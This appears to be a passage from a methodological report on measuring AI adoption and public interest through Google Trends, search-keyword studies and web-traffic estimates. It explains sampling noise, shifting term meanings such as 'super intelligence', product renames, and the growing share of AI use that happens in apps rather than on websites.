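Moon and Barlev suggest that analysts who see a jump at a known change adjust the data or add a variable to their model marking the dates after the change. This works if the change shifted the whole series by a fixed amount, but less well if the new sample also changed how noisy the series is or affected some terms more than others. Checking unrelated terms for a jump in the same week would at least show whether the problem exists.

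Some breaks in the data have no note marking them. Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their data on flu-related searches rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024 and stayed high. *Setting trends with google* (Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues, 2025) shows a sharp drop in the topic "organ donation" at the end of 2016, but no such drop in the search term with the same words. Anyone who uses a topic can check for such breaks by comparing it with its most common search term.

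Google can also change its search figures for past dates. Moon and Barlev tried to reproduce jumps that other researchers had found in searches such as "pregnancy" at the start of 2011, but the jumps were no longer in the data. In November 2023 they noticed that almost every term they looked up had spiked or collapsed worldwide on 30 October. When they repeated the requests on later days, the anomalies had disappeared. Someone who downloaded a chart of AI searches before then could have wrongly concluded that public interest in AI had suddenly fallen.

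### The Bondi spikes

Google Trends charts of rare search terms can be misleading. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, social media users shared charts that seemed to show searches for one attacker's name before the attack. Some of the spikes were in Israel, Iran or the United States. The users took them as evidence that people there had known about the attack in advance, and some concluded that the attacker was an Israeli agent. Similar claims had followed the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk that September.

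Google told Silk that it deliberately adds or removes small variations in the data to protect users' privacy. A spike in a rarely searched term may therefore not reflect any searches. Jacques Raubenheimer, a biostatistician at the University of Sydney, told Silk that scaling then magnifies this noise. If a name has almost no searches on any day, even a tiny fluctuation can be the highest point on the chart and score 100.

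Any real searches could also have had innocent explanations. Startup Daily's *How misinterpreting Google Trends data led to Bondi conspiracy theories* (2025) points out that other people have the same name, among them a Pakistani footballer. Many of the charts covered a single city, which increases random variation. Google may also assign a search to the wrong country, and the time zone on a short-period chart can make searches after an attack appear to come before it.

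The July 2026 version of Google's help page says that Trends data include "small and random fluctuations that don't represent actual search behavior". The page says this noise is always present but is most noticeable for terms with little or no search interest, and that users should not treat one-off spikes as evidence of individual searches. The September 2025 version did not mention added noise. It isn't clear whether Google introduced the noise between those dates or only started to describe it.

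Google also doesn't say whether it draws new noise for every sample. If it does, averaging several downloads will reduce both the noise and the sampling error. If it reuses the same noise for a given date, a false spike could appear in every download and look real.

### Rare AI terms and small regions

Most searches about AI that interest forecasters are much rarer than "ChatGPT". People may rarely search for phrases such as "AI extinction" or "AI alignment", the name of a safety researcher, or the title of a state bill outside the week they make the news. Splitting the counts by place or day makes them smaller still. Suppose a national sample contains 1,000 matches a week for a phrase. A state with 1 percent of the country's searches would have about 10 of those matches, with a typical error of 32 percent. On an average day the state would have one or two, and Google might show a zero.

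With only about 10 matches a week, even a doubling is hard to distinguish from chance. If the count rises from 10 one week to 20 the next, the difference of 10 has a typical error of about 5.5. A gap that large is suggestive if the analyst chose the two weeks in advance. It is much weaker evidence if the analyst picked the state with the biggest jump out of 50, since a few states would probably show a jump like that by chance.

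A few simple checks can catch the worst mistakes. An analyst can repeat the request the next day, since a spike that disappears was probably not real. They can also look up a made-up word for the same place and dates to see what pure noise looks like there. For AI, they can check "ChatGPT" on dates well before its release, when any score is almost certainly an error. Springer and colleagues cite research that found that, after the 2022 change, Google Trends sometimes showed data for terms on dates before anyone had coined them.

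The checks matter most when a large claim rests on a small rise. Before an analyst treats a jump in searches for a rare phrase, such as the rise in AI-risk searches between June and August 2025, as a change in public concern, they should check whether it appears in several downloads and in related phrases.

### How researchers handle the problem

Most published studies have not made these checks. In the review by Hölzl and colleagues, 26 studies downloaded more than one sample. Eleven of them used seven or more samples, nine used fewer, and six did not give the number. The practice is becoming more common, with no examples before 2014 and 19 in 2020 and 2021 combined, but the total number of studies was also growing quickly. Peer review didn't seem to help, as Hölzl and colleagues found no significant difference between peer-reviewed studies and the rest.

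In 24 percent of the studies, the reviewers could not find basic details, such as the region or the time unit, that others would need to repeat the request. The location from which a request is made may also matter. Hölzl and colleagues looked up "Barack Obama" through internet addresses in the United States, Germany and Austria and got different results, especially for recent searches and for the smaller Austrian market.

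They advise downloading the same series on several days and comparing the results before doing anything else. If the downloads differ only slightly, researchers can use the average and report the spread around it, for example with a confidence interval. If they differ a lot or slope in opposite directions, researchers should reconsider using Google Trends at all. Reporting the spread would also help readers of AI forecasts, because a rise in interest from 40 to 46 means little if repeated downloads of the same week range from 36 to 48.

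Google doesn't disclose its privacy threshold, so researchers can't set a minimum number of searches directly. Moon and Barlev instead recommend using series without zeros, and broadening the request to remove zeros. An analyst can combine several phrasings with plus signs, switch from daily to weekly scores, or look at a whole country instead of a state, but each step loses some detail. For example, adding "AI danger" and "AI risk" to "AI extinction" makes the series steadier but mixes people who fear human extinction with people worried about a faulty chatbot.

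If zeros remain, Moon and Barlev suggest treating them as missing and averaging the other scores across several days. This can overstate interest, because a term near the threshold may get a score mainly in downloads where chance produced more matches than usual.

Hölzl and colleagues also describe a way around the threshold. The researcher requests data for a common word such as "noodle", then for "noodle" and the rare term together, and subtracts the first series from the second. Google rounds its scale to whole numbers, which limits what this method can recover. If "noodle" has 1,000 matches in the sample and the rare term has 10, the rare term adds about 1 percent to the total, or at most one point on the scale.

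More elaborate cleaning can make search data useful. To forecast American flu hospitalizations, Djorno and colleagues combined flu-related searches that moved together, smoothed them using only data that would have been available at the time, and removed long-term trends. Raw search data made the forecasts worse than using no search data, while the cleaned data improved accuracy by 58 percent nationally and 24 percent at state level. Flu returns every winter and has years of official records, so it is fairly easy to learn which searches help predict it. AI use has no such cycle, so the same method might work less well for it.

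Saving the original files protects against later revisions. An archive should include the date and place of each download, the exact search terms and the settings. *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) is a larger, public archive of a year of real-time search trends from around the world, including more than 175,000 in the United States. It comes with a datasheet that describes how to use the data.

Archived downloads would make forecasting questions fairer. If a question is whether a term's score will pass 50, and repeated downloads range from 47 to 53, the answer depends on the day someone checks. The question's author could avoid this by using the average of, say, seven daily downloads and saving all seven files.

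## What people mean when they search for AI words

Averaging several downloads can't show why people typed a word, and their reasons may change from one year to the next. For AI words, this can happen when a word takes on a new meaning, or when a product is renamed or shares its name with something else. It can also happen when regular users no longer need Google to reach a chatbot, or when chatbots answer questions that people used to type into Google.

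### The "super intelligence" case

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. In September 2026 President Donald Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, including the chatbots people already have on their phones. On 22 September he said that official documents would use the term (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*), and a week later he signed an executive order replacing the old one (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

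American searches for "super intelligence" had roughly tripled by 13 October, while the rest of the world largely ignored the phrase (Cawley, 2026, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*). Trump's announcement explains the rise better than growing fear of machines that outsmart people, the phrase's older meaning, because that fear would probably have grown in other countries too. The fear was also too common in the United States to triple, since 88 percent of Americans in a CNN/SSRS poll that September were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans (Charles, 2026, *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*). People who were already worried could still have started to search more, so the poll doesn't rule out fear as part of the cause.

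The rise also doesn't show that Americans adopted the new name, since many may have searched for it to find out what Trump was talking about. In a late September YouGov poll, 53 percent thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). Two months later, CNN's data analyst Harry Enten found "artificial intelligence" ahead in all 50 states over a month of Google searches, as Charles reports.

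Enten's finding is compatible with the tripling, because a rare term can triple and still be rare. Cawley also reports that American interest in "AI" was falling at the time. If "artificial intelligence" scored 100 on a chart and "super intelligence" rose from 1 to 3, people switching to the new name could explain a fall of only about two points in the old name's score, so a larger fall would need another cause.

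Spelling might help to separate the two meanings, but many people don't use it consistently. Trump's order spells the term as two words, while writers on AI risk generally use one, and Google Trends treats the two spellings as different terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) spells Trump's name for AI as one word, and also includes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence in the older sense. Both meanings were still in use in December, so an analyst can't assume the new one after any particular date. Someone who wants to track fear of superhuman AI might do better with a phrase such as "AI takeover", although fewer people will search for it, which makes the data noisier.

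### Product names

Product names cause similar problems. Gemini is Google's chatbot and a star sign, and Claude is Anthropic's chatbot and a common French first name. Microsoft uses Copilot for a chatbot, for features in its office software and for a programming tool. Google's chatbot was called Bard until February 2024, so on a chart of searches for "Bard" it looks as if the product disappeared, though it was only renamed.

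The table below uses invented figures to show what a change of name does to the data. All figures are searches per 100,000.

| | Before the change | After the change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bard", for the chatbot | 20 | 2 | |
| "Bard", for poets | 5 | 5 | |
| "Gemini", for the chatbot | 0 | 30 | |
| "Gemini", for the star sign | 40 | 40 | |
| All searches for "Bard" | 25 | 7 | down 72% |
| All searches for "Gemini" | 40 | 70 | up 75% |
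| Both names together | 65 | 77 | up 18% |
| Chatbot searches only | 20 | 32 | up 60% |

Adding the names together removes the false collapse, but searches for the star sign still hide most of the growth. An analyst could estimate searches for the older meanings from the years before the chatbot existed and subtract them. In this example, subtracting 45 from both totals gives the right answer of 20 and 32. This works only if interest in poets and astrology stays the same. The baseline should also come from the same month of an earlier year, since people may look up Gemini more in May and June, when those born under the sign have their birthdays.

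"Gemini" topped Google's list of trending searches for 2025, according to *Google's Top Trending Search Term of 2025 Might Surprise You* (Small, 2025). Gemini is also a star sign, but the list ranks searches by how much they grew since the previous year, and interest in astrology is unlikely to have surged. Because the list measures growth rather than the total number of searches, it doesn't show that Gemini had more users than ChatGPT.

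People can reach some AI products without searching for their names. Google's AI Mode, for example, can be opened from Google's own page. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) reports that AI Mode passed a billion monthly users within a year of its American launch. Few of those users would have had to search for "AI Mode", so a ranking of AI products by searches for their names would probably place it far too low.

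### Searches made only to reach a site

Many people type a site's name into Google because it is quicker than typing the address. A few such searches account for a large share of Google's traffic. According to a study cited in Tech.co's *Donald Trump, Diddy and Demure Among Most Googled Terms of 2024*, 148 keywords make up 15 percent of all searches. Someone who types "ChatGPT" may want to read news about the company, learn how the chatbot works, or just open it.

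People who have a chatbot's app or a bookmark seldom need to search for its name, so searches for the name may follow the number of new users more closely than the total number of users. The figures are for every 100 residents of an imaginary country where each new user searches for the name 12 times in their first year and twice in every later year, and nobody stops using the chatbot.

| Year | Users | New users | Searches for the name |
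|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 190 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 400 |
| 4 | 70 | 20 | 340 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 260 |

Searches for the chatbot peak in year 3, when it is gaining new users fastest. By year 5, searches have fallen by 35 percent, even though the number of users has risen by 60 percent. A forecaster who treated the search peak as the peak in popularity would place it at least two years too early. The same effect distorts comparisons between countries, because a country where people are just starting to use AI can have more searches than one where most people already use it.

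The problem is smaller over a few weeks, because habits don't change much in that time. Ben-Zion and colleagues, who studied searches for physics concepts, also looked at searches for ChatGPT in Google's Science category. In all five countries they compared, these searches dropped during academic holidays and recovered when teaching resumed. Students probably used ChatGPT less for coursework in those weeks. But testing for a decline like the one from year 3 to year 5 in the table requires data on what adopters do after their first visits, such as records from browsing panels.

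### Are chatbots replacing searches?

If chatbots answer questions that people used to type into Google, searches for those questions should fall as AI use grows. Physics terms are useful for testing this because most people who look them up are students. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite an earlier study of an American physics exam that students took online without supervision in spring 2020. Searches for basic mechanics concepts rose more than tenfold when the exam began and dropped back after the deadline. Students evidently search when they are stuck, and a chatbot could also help them at those times.

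Ben-Zion and colleagues compared average search interest in the academic years 2022–23 and 2024–25. The table shows the change for four concepts in selected countries. The last column gives average search interest in ChatGPT within the Science category, on a common scale for the five countries they compared.

| Place | Kinetic energy | Newton's laws | Electric charge | Electric field | Interest in ChatGPT |
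|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −28% | −40% | −26% | −26% | – |
| India | −18% | −36% | −21% | −10% | 60 |
| Brazil | −46% | −40% | −35% | 0% | 41 |
| Argentina | −24% | −34% | −56% | −22% | 31 |
| United States | −3% | −36% | −11% | +7% | 24 |
| United Kingdom | −8% | −33% | −14% | +5% | 20 |
| Japan | 0% | −23% | +5% | +2% | – |
| Iran | +20% | +4% | +20% | +24% | – |

The best evidence that AI caused the decline comes from Iran. Google is the main search engine there, but access to ChatGPT is limited, and searches rose for all four concepts. The researchers suggest that Iran approximates what would have happened elsewhere without AI. But it is only one country, and the rise for Newton's laws was too small to distinguish from chance. The index measures shares of searches, so the Iranian figures could also have risen because people made fewer other searches, for instance during internet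 restrictions.

Other countries fit less well with the researchers' argument that searches fell most where interest in ChatGPT was highest. India had the highest interest of the five, but searches there fell less than they did worldwide for every concept. Access to AI also can't explain why American searches fell by 36 percent for Newton's laws and only 3 percent for kinetic energy, since students could ask the same chatbots about both.

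The researchers suggest that language explains some of the differences. English speakers already had plenty of good physics pages, so a chatbot that explains things in the user's own language may have been more useful to everyone else. They also found larger falls in mechanics than in electromagnetism, and suggest that chatbots were worse at the diagrams that electromagnetism depends on. An 11 percent worldwide rise in searches for "free body diagram", a drawing of the forces on an object, fits this explanation. But searches for three basic types of electrical circuit, which students also learn about from diagrams, fell by 41 to 79 percent. Searches for "electric dipole" more than tripled. A change in students' habits seems unlikely to have caused this, and Google may have changed which searches it counts under that topic.

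A growing total is another possible explanation for the falls. In August 2025, as the period of the study ended, Google's head of search wrote that people were searching more than ever (Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). If the number of searches for kinetic energy had stayed the same, its share would have fallen by 28 percent if total searches had grown by 40 percent in two years:

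1 / (1 − 0.284) ≈ 1.40

Growth that fast seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, though slower growth could explain part of it. Wikipedia page views provide a check because they are counts, not shares. Views of the article on kinetic energy fell by 24 percent in English, 56 percent in Spanish and 73 percent in Hindi, so people were reading less about the concept on Wikipedia, whatever happened to Google's total. But they may still have been searching for it and reading an AI-written summary instead of the article. Google now puts these summaries above many results, and Reid acknowledges that people who want a quick answer may not click further.

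The study also has almost no data from before ChatGPT's release, which came three months into the first academic year, so it can't show whether the decline had already begun. Moon and Barlev noted that science-related searches had been losing share for many years in many countries. Students may also have moved to other services. *Kids don't 'Google it' anymore* (Gioino, 2026) describes young people who ask a chatbot, a voice assistant or an app like TikTok, but gives no figures for how many do each. AI probably explains some of the fall in physics searches, but these data don't show how much.

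### The 29 percent figure and Google's record

In July 2026 a much larger study by Fractl, a marketing agency, seemed to show that people were abandoning search. The agency analysed about a million popular keywords with data from Semrush and reported a "29% drop". PPC Land described this as a 29 percent decline in search volume, and noted that it exceeded the research firm Gartner's February 2024 forecast that traditional search volume would fall by 25 percent by 2026.

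Google had reported the opposite a few months earlier. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "queries are at an all-time high" in the first quarter of 2026. Mohan, a vice president at Google, said the company's new AI features were the main reason.

The way Fractl calculated the 29 percent explains most of the conflict. It sorted keywords by whether their monthly searches had fallen or risen by more than 15 percent in a year, then added up the search volume in each group.

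| Keywords | Monthly searches | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 15% | 10.29 billion | 29% |
| Rose by more than 15% | 10.31 billion | 29% |
| All others | 14.8 billion | 42% |
| Total | 35.4 billion | 100% |

Keywords that were losing searches made up 29 percent of the volume. This doesn't mean that searches fell by 29 percent, because a keyword's whole volume counts toward that figure even if it lost only a few searches. Some searches go out of fashion every year, so we would need the same calculation for a year before ChatGPT to know whether 29 percent is unusual.

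Fractl also concluded that total demand was "essentially flat", with a net gain of 16.8 million searches a month, but this number appears to be the difference between the total volumes of the rising and falling keywords, not a change over time. If one keyword fell from 200 searches to 100 while another rose from 50 to 100, that difference would be zero, even though total searches had dropped from 250 to 200. The published figures don't show whether searches for the million keywords rose or fell overall, so they can't be used to test Gartner's forecast.

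Fractl's figures on types of search are more informative about AI, but they don't fit a simple pattern of chatbots replacing search. Informational searches had the lowest rate of decline, at 19 percent, even though chatbots are good at answering factual questions. The rate was 36 percent for searches that compare products and 34 percent for those close to a purchase. Fractl points out that AI can also create searches, because someone who asks a chatbot to recommend software may then look up the products it names.

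In the agency's survey of 1,004 American consumers, 70 percent said they used AI more than a year earlier, but only 17 percent said they used search engines less. About a third had moved how-to questions from Google to AI, and a tenth had moved searches for local businesses. Thirty-five percent hadn't replaced search with AI for anything. Almost half of the respondents were millennials and only 9 percent were baby boomers, so these shares may not hold for the country as a whole. They do suggest that most people use AI alongside search rather than simply replacing it.

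Google has an obvious reason to reassure investors and has not published the number of queries behind its claim of a record. It is also unclear what counts as a query. AI Mode allows follow-up questions, so a person who asks four questions to plan one trip may add four to the total. By July, Google was describing AI Overviews and AI Mode as one search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The record is probably real, but some of the increase may come from people asking more questions per task.

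### Longer queries and fixed lists

Even if searches for Fractl's keywords had really fallen, Google's total searches could still have reached a record, because people's queries are becoming longer and more varied. For example, if most people looking for a chatbot used to type "ai chatbot" and many now type full questions such as "which ai chatbot is best for checking french homework", searches for the shorter phrase could fall while total searches rose.

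| Monthly searches | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly "ai chatbot" | 100,000 | 60,000 | down 40% |
| Thousands of longer versions | 50,000 | 110,000 | up 120% |
| Total | 150,000 | 170,000 | up 13% |

A study like Fractl's, which covers only keywords with at least 10,000 searches a month, would include the first row and almost none of the second. It would show a 40 percent fall even though total interest grew.

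There is some evidence that searches are getting longer. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode* compares searches that led Google to show ads in January 2025 and August 2026. The share with one or two words fell from 42 to 24 percent, while the share with three or four words rose from 33 to 48 percent. The share with five or more words rose only from 25 to 28 percent, so most of the shift was towards slightly longer phrases rather than full sentences. The data only cover searches that led to ads, so a change in where Google places ads could explain part of the shift.

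The difference is larger in AI Mode, where the average query is three times as long as a traditional search, according to Mohan, and the number of queries more than doubled every quarter in the first year. These queries may not appear in Google Trends. Momentic's *Google publishes a report on how people use AI Mode* points out that Google's own report used trends data that the public tool doesn't include. Google hasn't made clear whether AI Mode queries also count towards the ordinary index. If they don't, people who switch to AI Mode will seem to have stopped searching, although they are still on Google and using more AI than before.

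The effect on a fixed list of keywords depends on its coverage, meaning the share of relevant searches that it catches:

searches on the list = all relevant searches × coverage

In the example, coverage fell from 67 percent to 35 percent, which outweighed the growth in total searches. Only Google could measure coverage directly, so an outside analyst sees the product of coverage and total searches and can't tell which one changed. Google Trends is less affected than a list of exact phrases, because the term "ai chatbot" also matches longer queries that contain both words. But it still misses queries like "what can I use to check my french homework". Any index built on a fixed set of words carries this risk, including one based on the 20 AI-related search terms in *Coupled-NeuralHP*. A decline in such an index could mean that the public has lost interest, or only that people now phrase their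 questions differently.

### Checking what a term means

Charting Gemini by Google's topic for the product, instead of by search term, should exclude most astrology searches. Category filters can also help. Ben-Zion and colleagues used both methods, and compared results from Google's broad Science category with those from its narrower Physics category. In 24 comparisons, the correlations were above 0.95. The choice between the two categories mattered little, but this doesn't prove that either one captured the right searches. The strange jump in "electric dipole" appeared despite both precautions.

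Analysts can also compare Google's related queries from one period to the next. If "trump" appears beside "super intelligence" in October 2026 but not in August, what people mean by the term has probably changed. Analysts can then use a minus sign to exclude searches that mention Trump. Neither step clarifies what people mean when they type only "super intelligence", and they may be the majority.

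A basket of several terms protects against changes in how people use any one of them. Adding "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" keeps people who switch names in the count, as does adding "Bard" to "Gemini". But if an analyst adds up the searches, a very common term such as "AI" will dominate the total. And if every user moves from Google to an app, searches for all the product names will fall together, and so will the basket.

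New words also have to enter the basket, and adding them all at once creates a jump in the index. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when people start buying new products. They join the old and new baskets through a period that both cover, as analysts do with Google Trends files. Analysts could update an AI index the same way every year to remove the jump, but they would still have to decide which new words belong.

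The most direct check is to repeat Mellon's comparison of searches with survey answers in each period. If searches for ChatGPT rose with surveyed use in 2024 but not in 2026, a forecaster should stop using the 2024 relationship. Such checks need regular surveys, which many countries lack, and they can come too late. The report that searches for "super intelligence" had tripled came only three weeks after Trump's announcement about official documents, so an analyst who checked once a year what people meant by the term could have missed the change for months.

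## Web-traffic estimates and browsing panels

Visits to chatbot websites are a measure that avoids some of the ambiguity of search data. But AI companies hold the server records needed for an exact count, so outsiders have to estimate visits from samples. These estimates are fairly good at showing which of two websites is more popular, but they are a poor guide to total AI use. Most use now seems to take place in phone apps and other software, so the total can double without any change in site visits.

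### How companies estimate traffic

A measurement company can record visits on people's devices, on the websites, or in the network between them. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compares these three methods. Software on a device records every site the device's owner opens, but only if the owner agreed to install it. Code on a website counts almost everyone who arrives, but usually only the site's owner sees the results. Network data, such as records bought from internet providers, cover many sites but show little of what people do there.

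Similarweb combines data from its panel and from internet providers with visit counts that some websites and apps share with it. It uses the shared counts in the models that estimate traffic for the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose 3 percent of a panel opened a chatbot's site last month, in a country with 50 million web users. Scaling up gives 1.5 million visitors. If sites that share their own counts typically have 20 percent more visitors than their panel-based estimates, the model might raise the chatbot's estimate to 1.8 million. That correction is right only if the panel undercounts visitors to the chatbot and to those sites at the same rate.

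A visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, or at midnight. Someone who works with ChatGPT all morning may therefore make only one recorded visit, while someone who asks a quick question every hour from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. may make eight.

Semrush, the source of the World Bank's estimates, sells similar figures. Jansen and colleagues classified it in 2022 as a user of network data. It now owns Datos, a browsing panel with tens of millions of desktop users in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Datos reports the share of its panel's activity that goes to each kind of site.

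Comscore's panel consists of American households that install a tracking program in exchange for free software or other rewards. According to *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Comscore discards visits shorter than three seconds and tries to remove automated ones. Researchers can buy the underlying records and follow the same household for years.

StatCounter bases its chatbot market shares on clicks that bring people from a chatbot to the many websites that carry its tracking code. Most chatbot use produces no such click. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found in Comscore's data that only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Over ten months, about three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded click from it.

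Market shares based on these clicks also depend on how a chatbot presents its links. If two chatbots each have 1,000 sessions, and users click a link in 5 percent of the first chatbot's sessions and 10 percent of the second's, the second will appear to have two thirds of the market.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, ranks AI services on its Radar site largely by how often devices look up each service's internet address. Both apps and browsers make these lookups, so the ranking can reflect app use that counts of site visits miss. But it doesn't show how many users a service has, and a device can look up an address in the background without anyone sending a message.

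### How accurate the estimates are

Jansen and colleagues compared Similarweb's estimates for 86 websites with the sites' own counts from Google Analytics, which website owners use to record visitors. The data are monthly averages for the year starting in September 2019. The last column shows how closely the two sources agreed on how the sites ranked, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Measure | Google Analytics | Similarweb | Difference | Agreement on order |
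|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, all sites | 1,704 million | 1,060 million | 38% lower | 0.95 |
| Unique visitors, all sites | 835 million | 439 million | 47% lower | 0.97 |
| Average visit length | 203 seconds | 464 seconds | 128% longer | 0.54 |

The paper gives smaller differences of 19.4 percent for visits and 38.7 percent for visitors, which may be averages that weight all sites equally. The differences in the table come from the totals, which are more relevant to a site as large as ChatGPT's.

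The estimates ranked sites by visits well but measured visit length poorly. This is a problem for the OECD.AI series, which uses visit length as a proxy for intensity. The rise of about a minute in that series is small compared with the errors that Jansen and colleagues found, although a constant error would not create a rise.

Google Analytics is also inaccurate, because it counts browsers rather than people. Someone who visits a site from a laptop and a work computer counts as two visitors, so some of the 47 percent gap may be an overcount by Google Analytics.

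The test may also overstate Similarweb's accuracy. Every site in it had shared its Google Analytics data with the company, which trains its models on such data, so errors could be larger for sites that keep their counts private. The researchers started with 91 sites but dropped five because the two sources differed by orders of magnitude, with no pattern that would explain why. An analyst who looks up a single AI site cannot tell whether its estimate is similarly far off.

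A fixed correction can't remove the error. Jansen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 487 Czech websites in which Similarweb's estimates tended to be too high. The estimates were within 30 percent of the other source's figures for only about half the sites.

Similarweb tells customers to expect its estimates to match the trends in a site's own data, but not the exact numbers. Forecasters mostly need trends, so that would be enough. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a report by the marketing agency Graphite, tested this claim by comparing Similarweb's estimates of monthly search traffic with eight websites' own data from September 2024 to November 2025. The median correlation was 0.86 and the lowest was 0.46, so the estimates usually moved in the right direction, but not always.

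A correlation also can't show whether an estimate gets the size of a change right. If the estimate rose by 10 percent every time the real count rose by 20 percent, the correlation would be almost perfect, but a forecaster using the estimate would see only half the growth.

The estimates can also change for reasons unrelated to actual traffic. Similarweb has released a new version of its data with revised models, so figures saved before and after an update may not be comparable. Similarweb also shows no data for a site that had fewer than 5,000 visits in the latest month, even if the site was more popular earlier. Small AI tools that lose their users can therefore disappear from the data along with their history, which would make the surviving tools look more typical than they are.

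### Use that leaves no visit

Even a perfect count of visits to chatbot websites would miss many ways of using AI.

| How someone uses AI | What a count of chatbot-site visits records |
|---|---|
| Asks a question in a phone app | Nothing |
| Uses a company's product that sends requests to a model through an API | Nothing, however many requests it sends |
| Gives a task to a coding agent on their own computer | Nothing, or one visit to sign in |
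| Reads an AI summary in Google Search | Nothing, since the visit is to Google |
| Drafts a letter with AI built into office software | Nothing |
| Talks to an assistant built into a phone | Nothing |

Similarweb's report on AI use leaves out APIs, desktop apps and AI features inside other apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*. This omission matters more as companies add AI to software people already have.

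Phone apps are probably the largest gap in web-traffic estimates of consumer chatbot use. Graphite combined Similarweb's web and app data for ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and Claude, and found that apps accounted for 83 percent of sessions worldwide and 75 percent in the United States. With apps included, the five chatbots' sessions equaled 56 percent of search engine visits worldwide and 34 percent in the United States.

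These shares may overstate the role of apps. A web visit continues through pauses of up to 30 minutes, while app sessions follow no such rule. Somebody who opens ChatGPT three times in 20 minutes could therefore have three app sessions but only one web visit. Graphite had no independent app data to check its estimates against, and its author says he has a financial interest in arguing that AI is large and growing. Still, apps would remain the larger channel worldwide even if the true number of app sessions were half the estimate.

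*Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes an updated report that put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month, up from Graphite's earlier estimate of 45 billion. The update no longer compares AI with search engines because the comparison could not be made reliably.

*State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot, search and assistant growth* (2026) notes that one major set of app estimates covers only Apple's and Google's stores. It therefore misses most phones in China, where people mainly use other stores. Adding app users to web users counts many people twice. To avoid this, Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) estimates the number of unique users across apps and the web.

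The next table uses invented figures for a country where AI use doubles in a year but visits to chatbot websites stay the same. All figures are in millions of sessions a month.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot websites | 100 | 100 | none |
| Phone apps | 60 | 170 | up 183% |
| AI in search and office software | 30 | 90 | up 200% |
| Coding tools | 10 | 40 | up 300% |
| All AI use | 200 | 400 | doubles |
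| Websites' share of use | 50% | 25% | halves |

The total follows from the visits and the websites' share:

all AI use = website visits / websites' share of use

An analyst who assumed that visits still captured 50 percent of sessions would report no growth. Small errors in this share also matter more as it shrinks. If 100 million visits represent 25 percent of sessions, there were 400 million sessions; if they represent 20 percent, there were 500 million.

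Websites' share of AI use appears to be falling. Similarweb found that visits to AI sites grew by 76 percent in a year while downloads of AI apps grew by 319 percent, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Similarweb Report Charts AI Growth*. These rates can't be used to calculate the size of the shift to apps, because downloads don't measure how much people use them.

AI use inside Google Search is especially hard to count. Google said in May 2026 that more than 2.5 billion people a month used AI Overviews, but many of them may only have seen a summary they hadn't asked for. AI Mode is a better sign of deliberate use because people have to open it. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in Similarweb's data in October. Search Engine Journal reports that Datos had put it at 0.13 percent of American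 desktop visits for the second quarter.

These two figures are closer than they look because search makes up only about a tenth of desktop activity in the Datos panel, so 0.13 percent of all visits is equivalent to roughly 1.3 percent of search. Growth between spring and October, or differences between the panels, could explain the remaining difference.

### New web addresses and the 2023 dip

Traffic data are tied to web addresses, which AI companies sometimes change. ChatGPT moved from chat.openai.com to chatgpt.com in May 2024. Google's chatbot got a new address when Bard became Gemini in February 2024, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, moved from a page on X to its own site in January 2025. Similarweb does not transfer a site's past traffic to its new address. ChatGPT therefore appears to take off in mid-2024 on a chart of chatgpt.com alone, and to collapse on a chart of its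 old address.

Graphite added together traffic to the old and new addresses for ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the right approach for visits, but it can overcount around the time of the move. Some redirects load the old page before sending the browser to the new one, and Similarweb counts a visit to each, so the sum counts one visit twice. Adding up unique visitors is riskier, because anyone who used both addresses in the same month counts twice. Graphite couldn't do the same for Grok because it had no data for the page on X, so its Grok series begins in January 2025.

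A real fall in visits can also mislead. Similarweb's estimate of worldwide visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about 10 percent in June 2023, the first monthly fall since launch. The estimate fell by about as much again in July and slightly in August, to about a fifth below its May level. Some commentators concluded that the novelty had worn off.

Visits recovered that autumn and passed their earlier peak in 2024. If they had kept falling by 10 percent a month, they would have dropped by about 72 percent in a year. By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting more than 800 million weekly users.

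School holidays probably caused part of the dip, as they do with searches for ChatGPT. Visits from the United States rose slightly in August, as schools there began to reopen. Some users may also have switched to the phone app, which came out for iPhones in May 2023 and for Android phones in July. Website data alone can't show how much each contributed, because a student on holiday and a student who has switched to the app both stop visiting the site. A comparison with the same months a year earlier would normally help identify seasonal changes, but ChatGPT did not exist in the summer of 2022.

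### AI's share of desktop activity

Datos put AI tools' share of desktop activity in early 2026 at 1.65 percent in the United States and 1.72 percent in the European Union and United Kingdom. PPC Land also gives monthly figures from the same report, but they are inconsistent with the quarterly ones.

| | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
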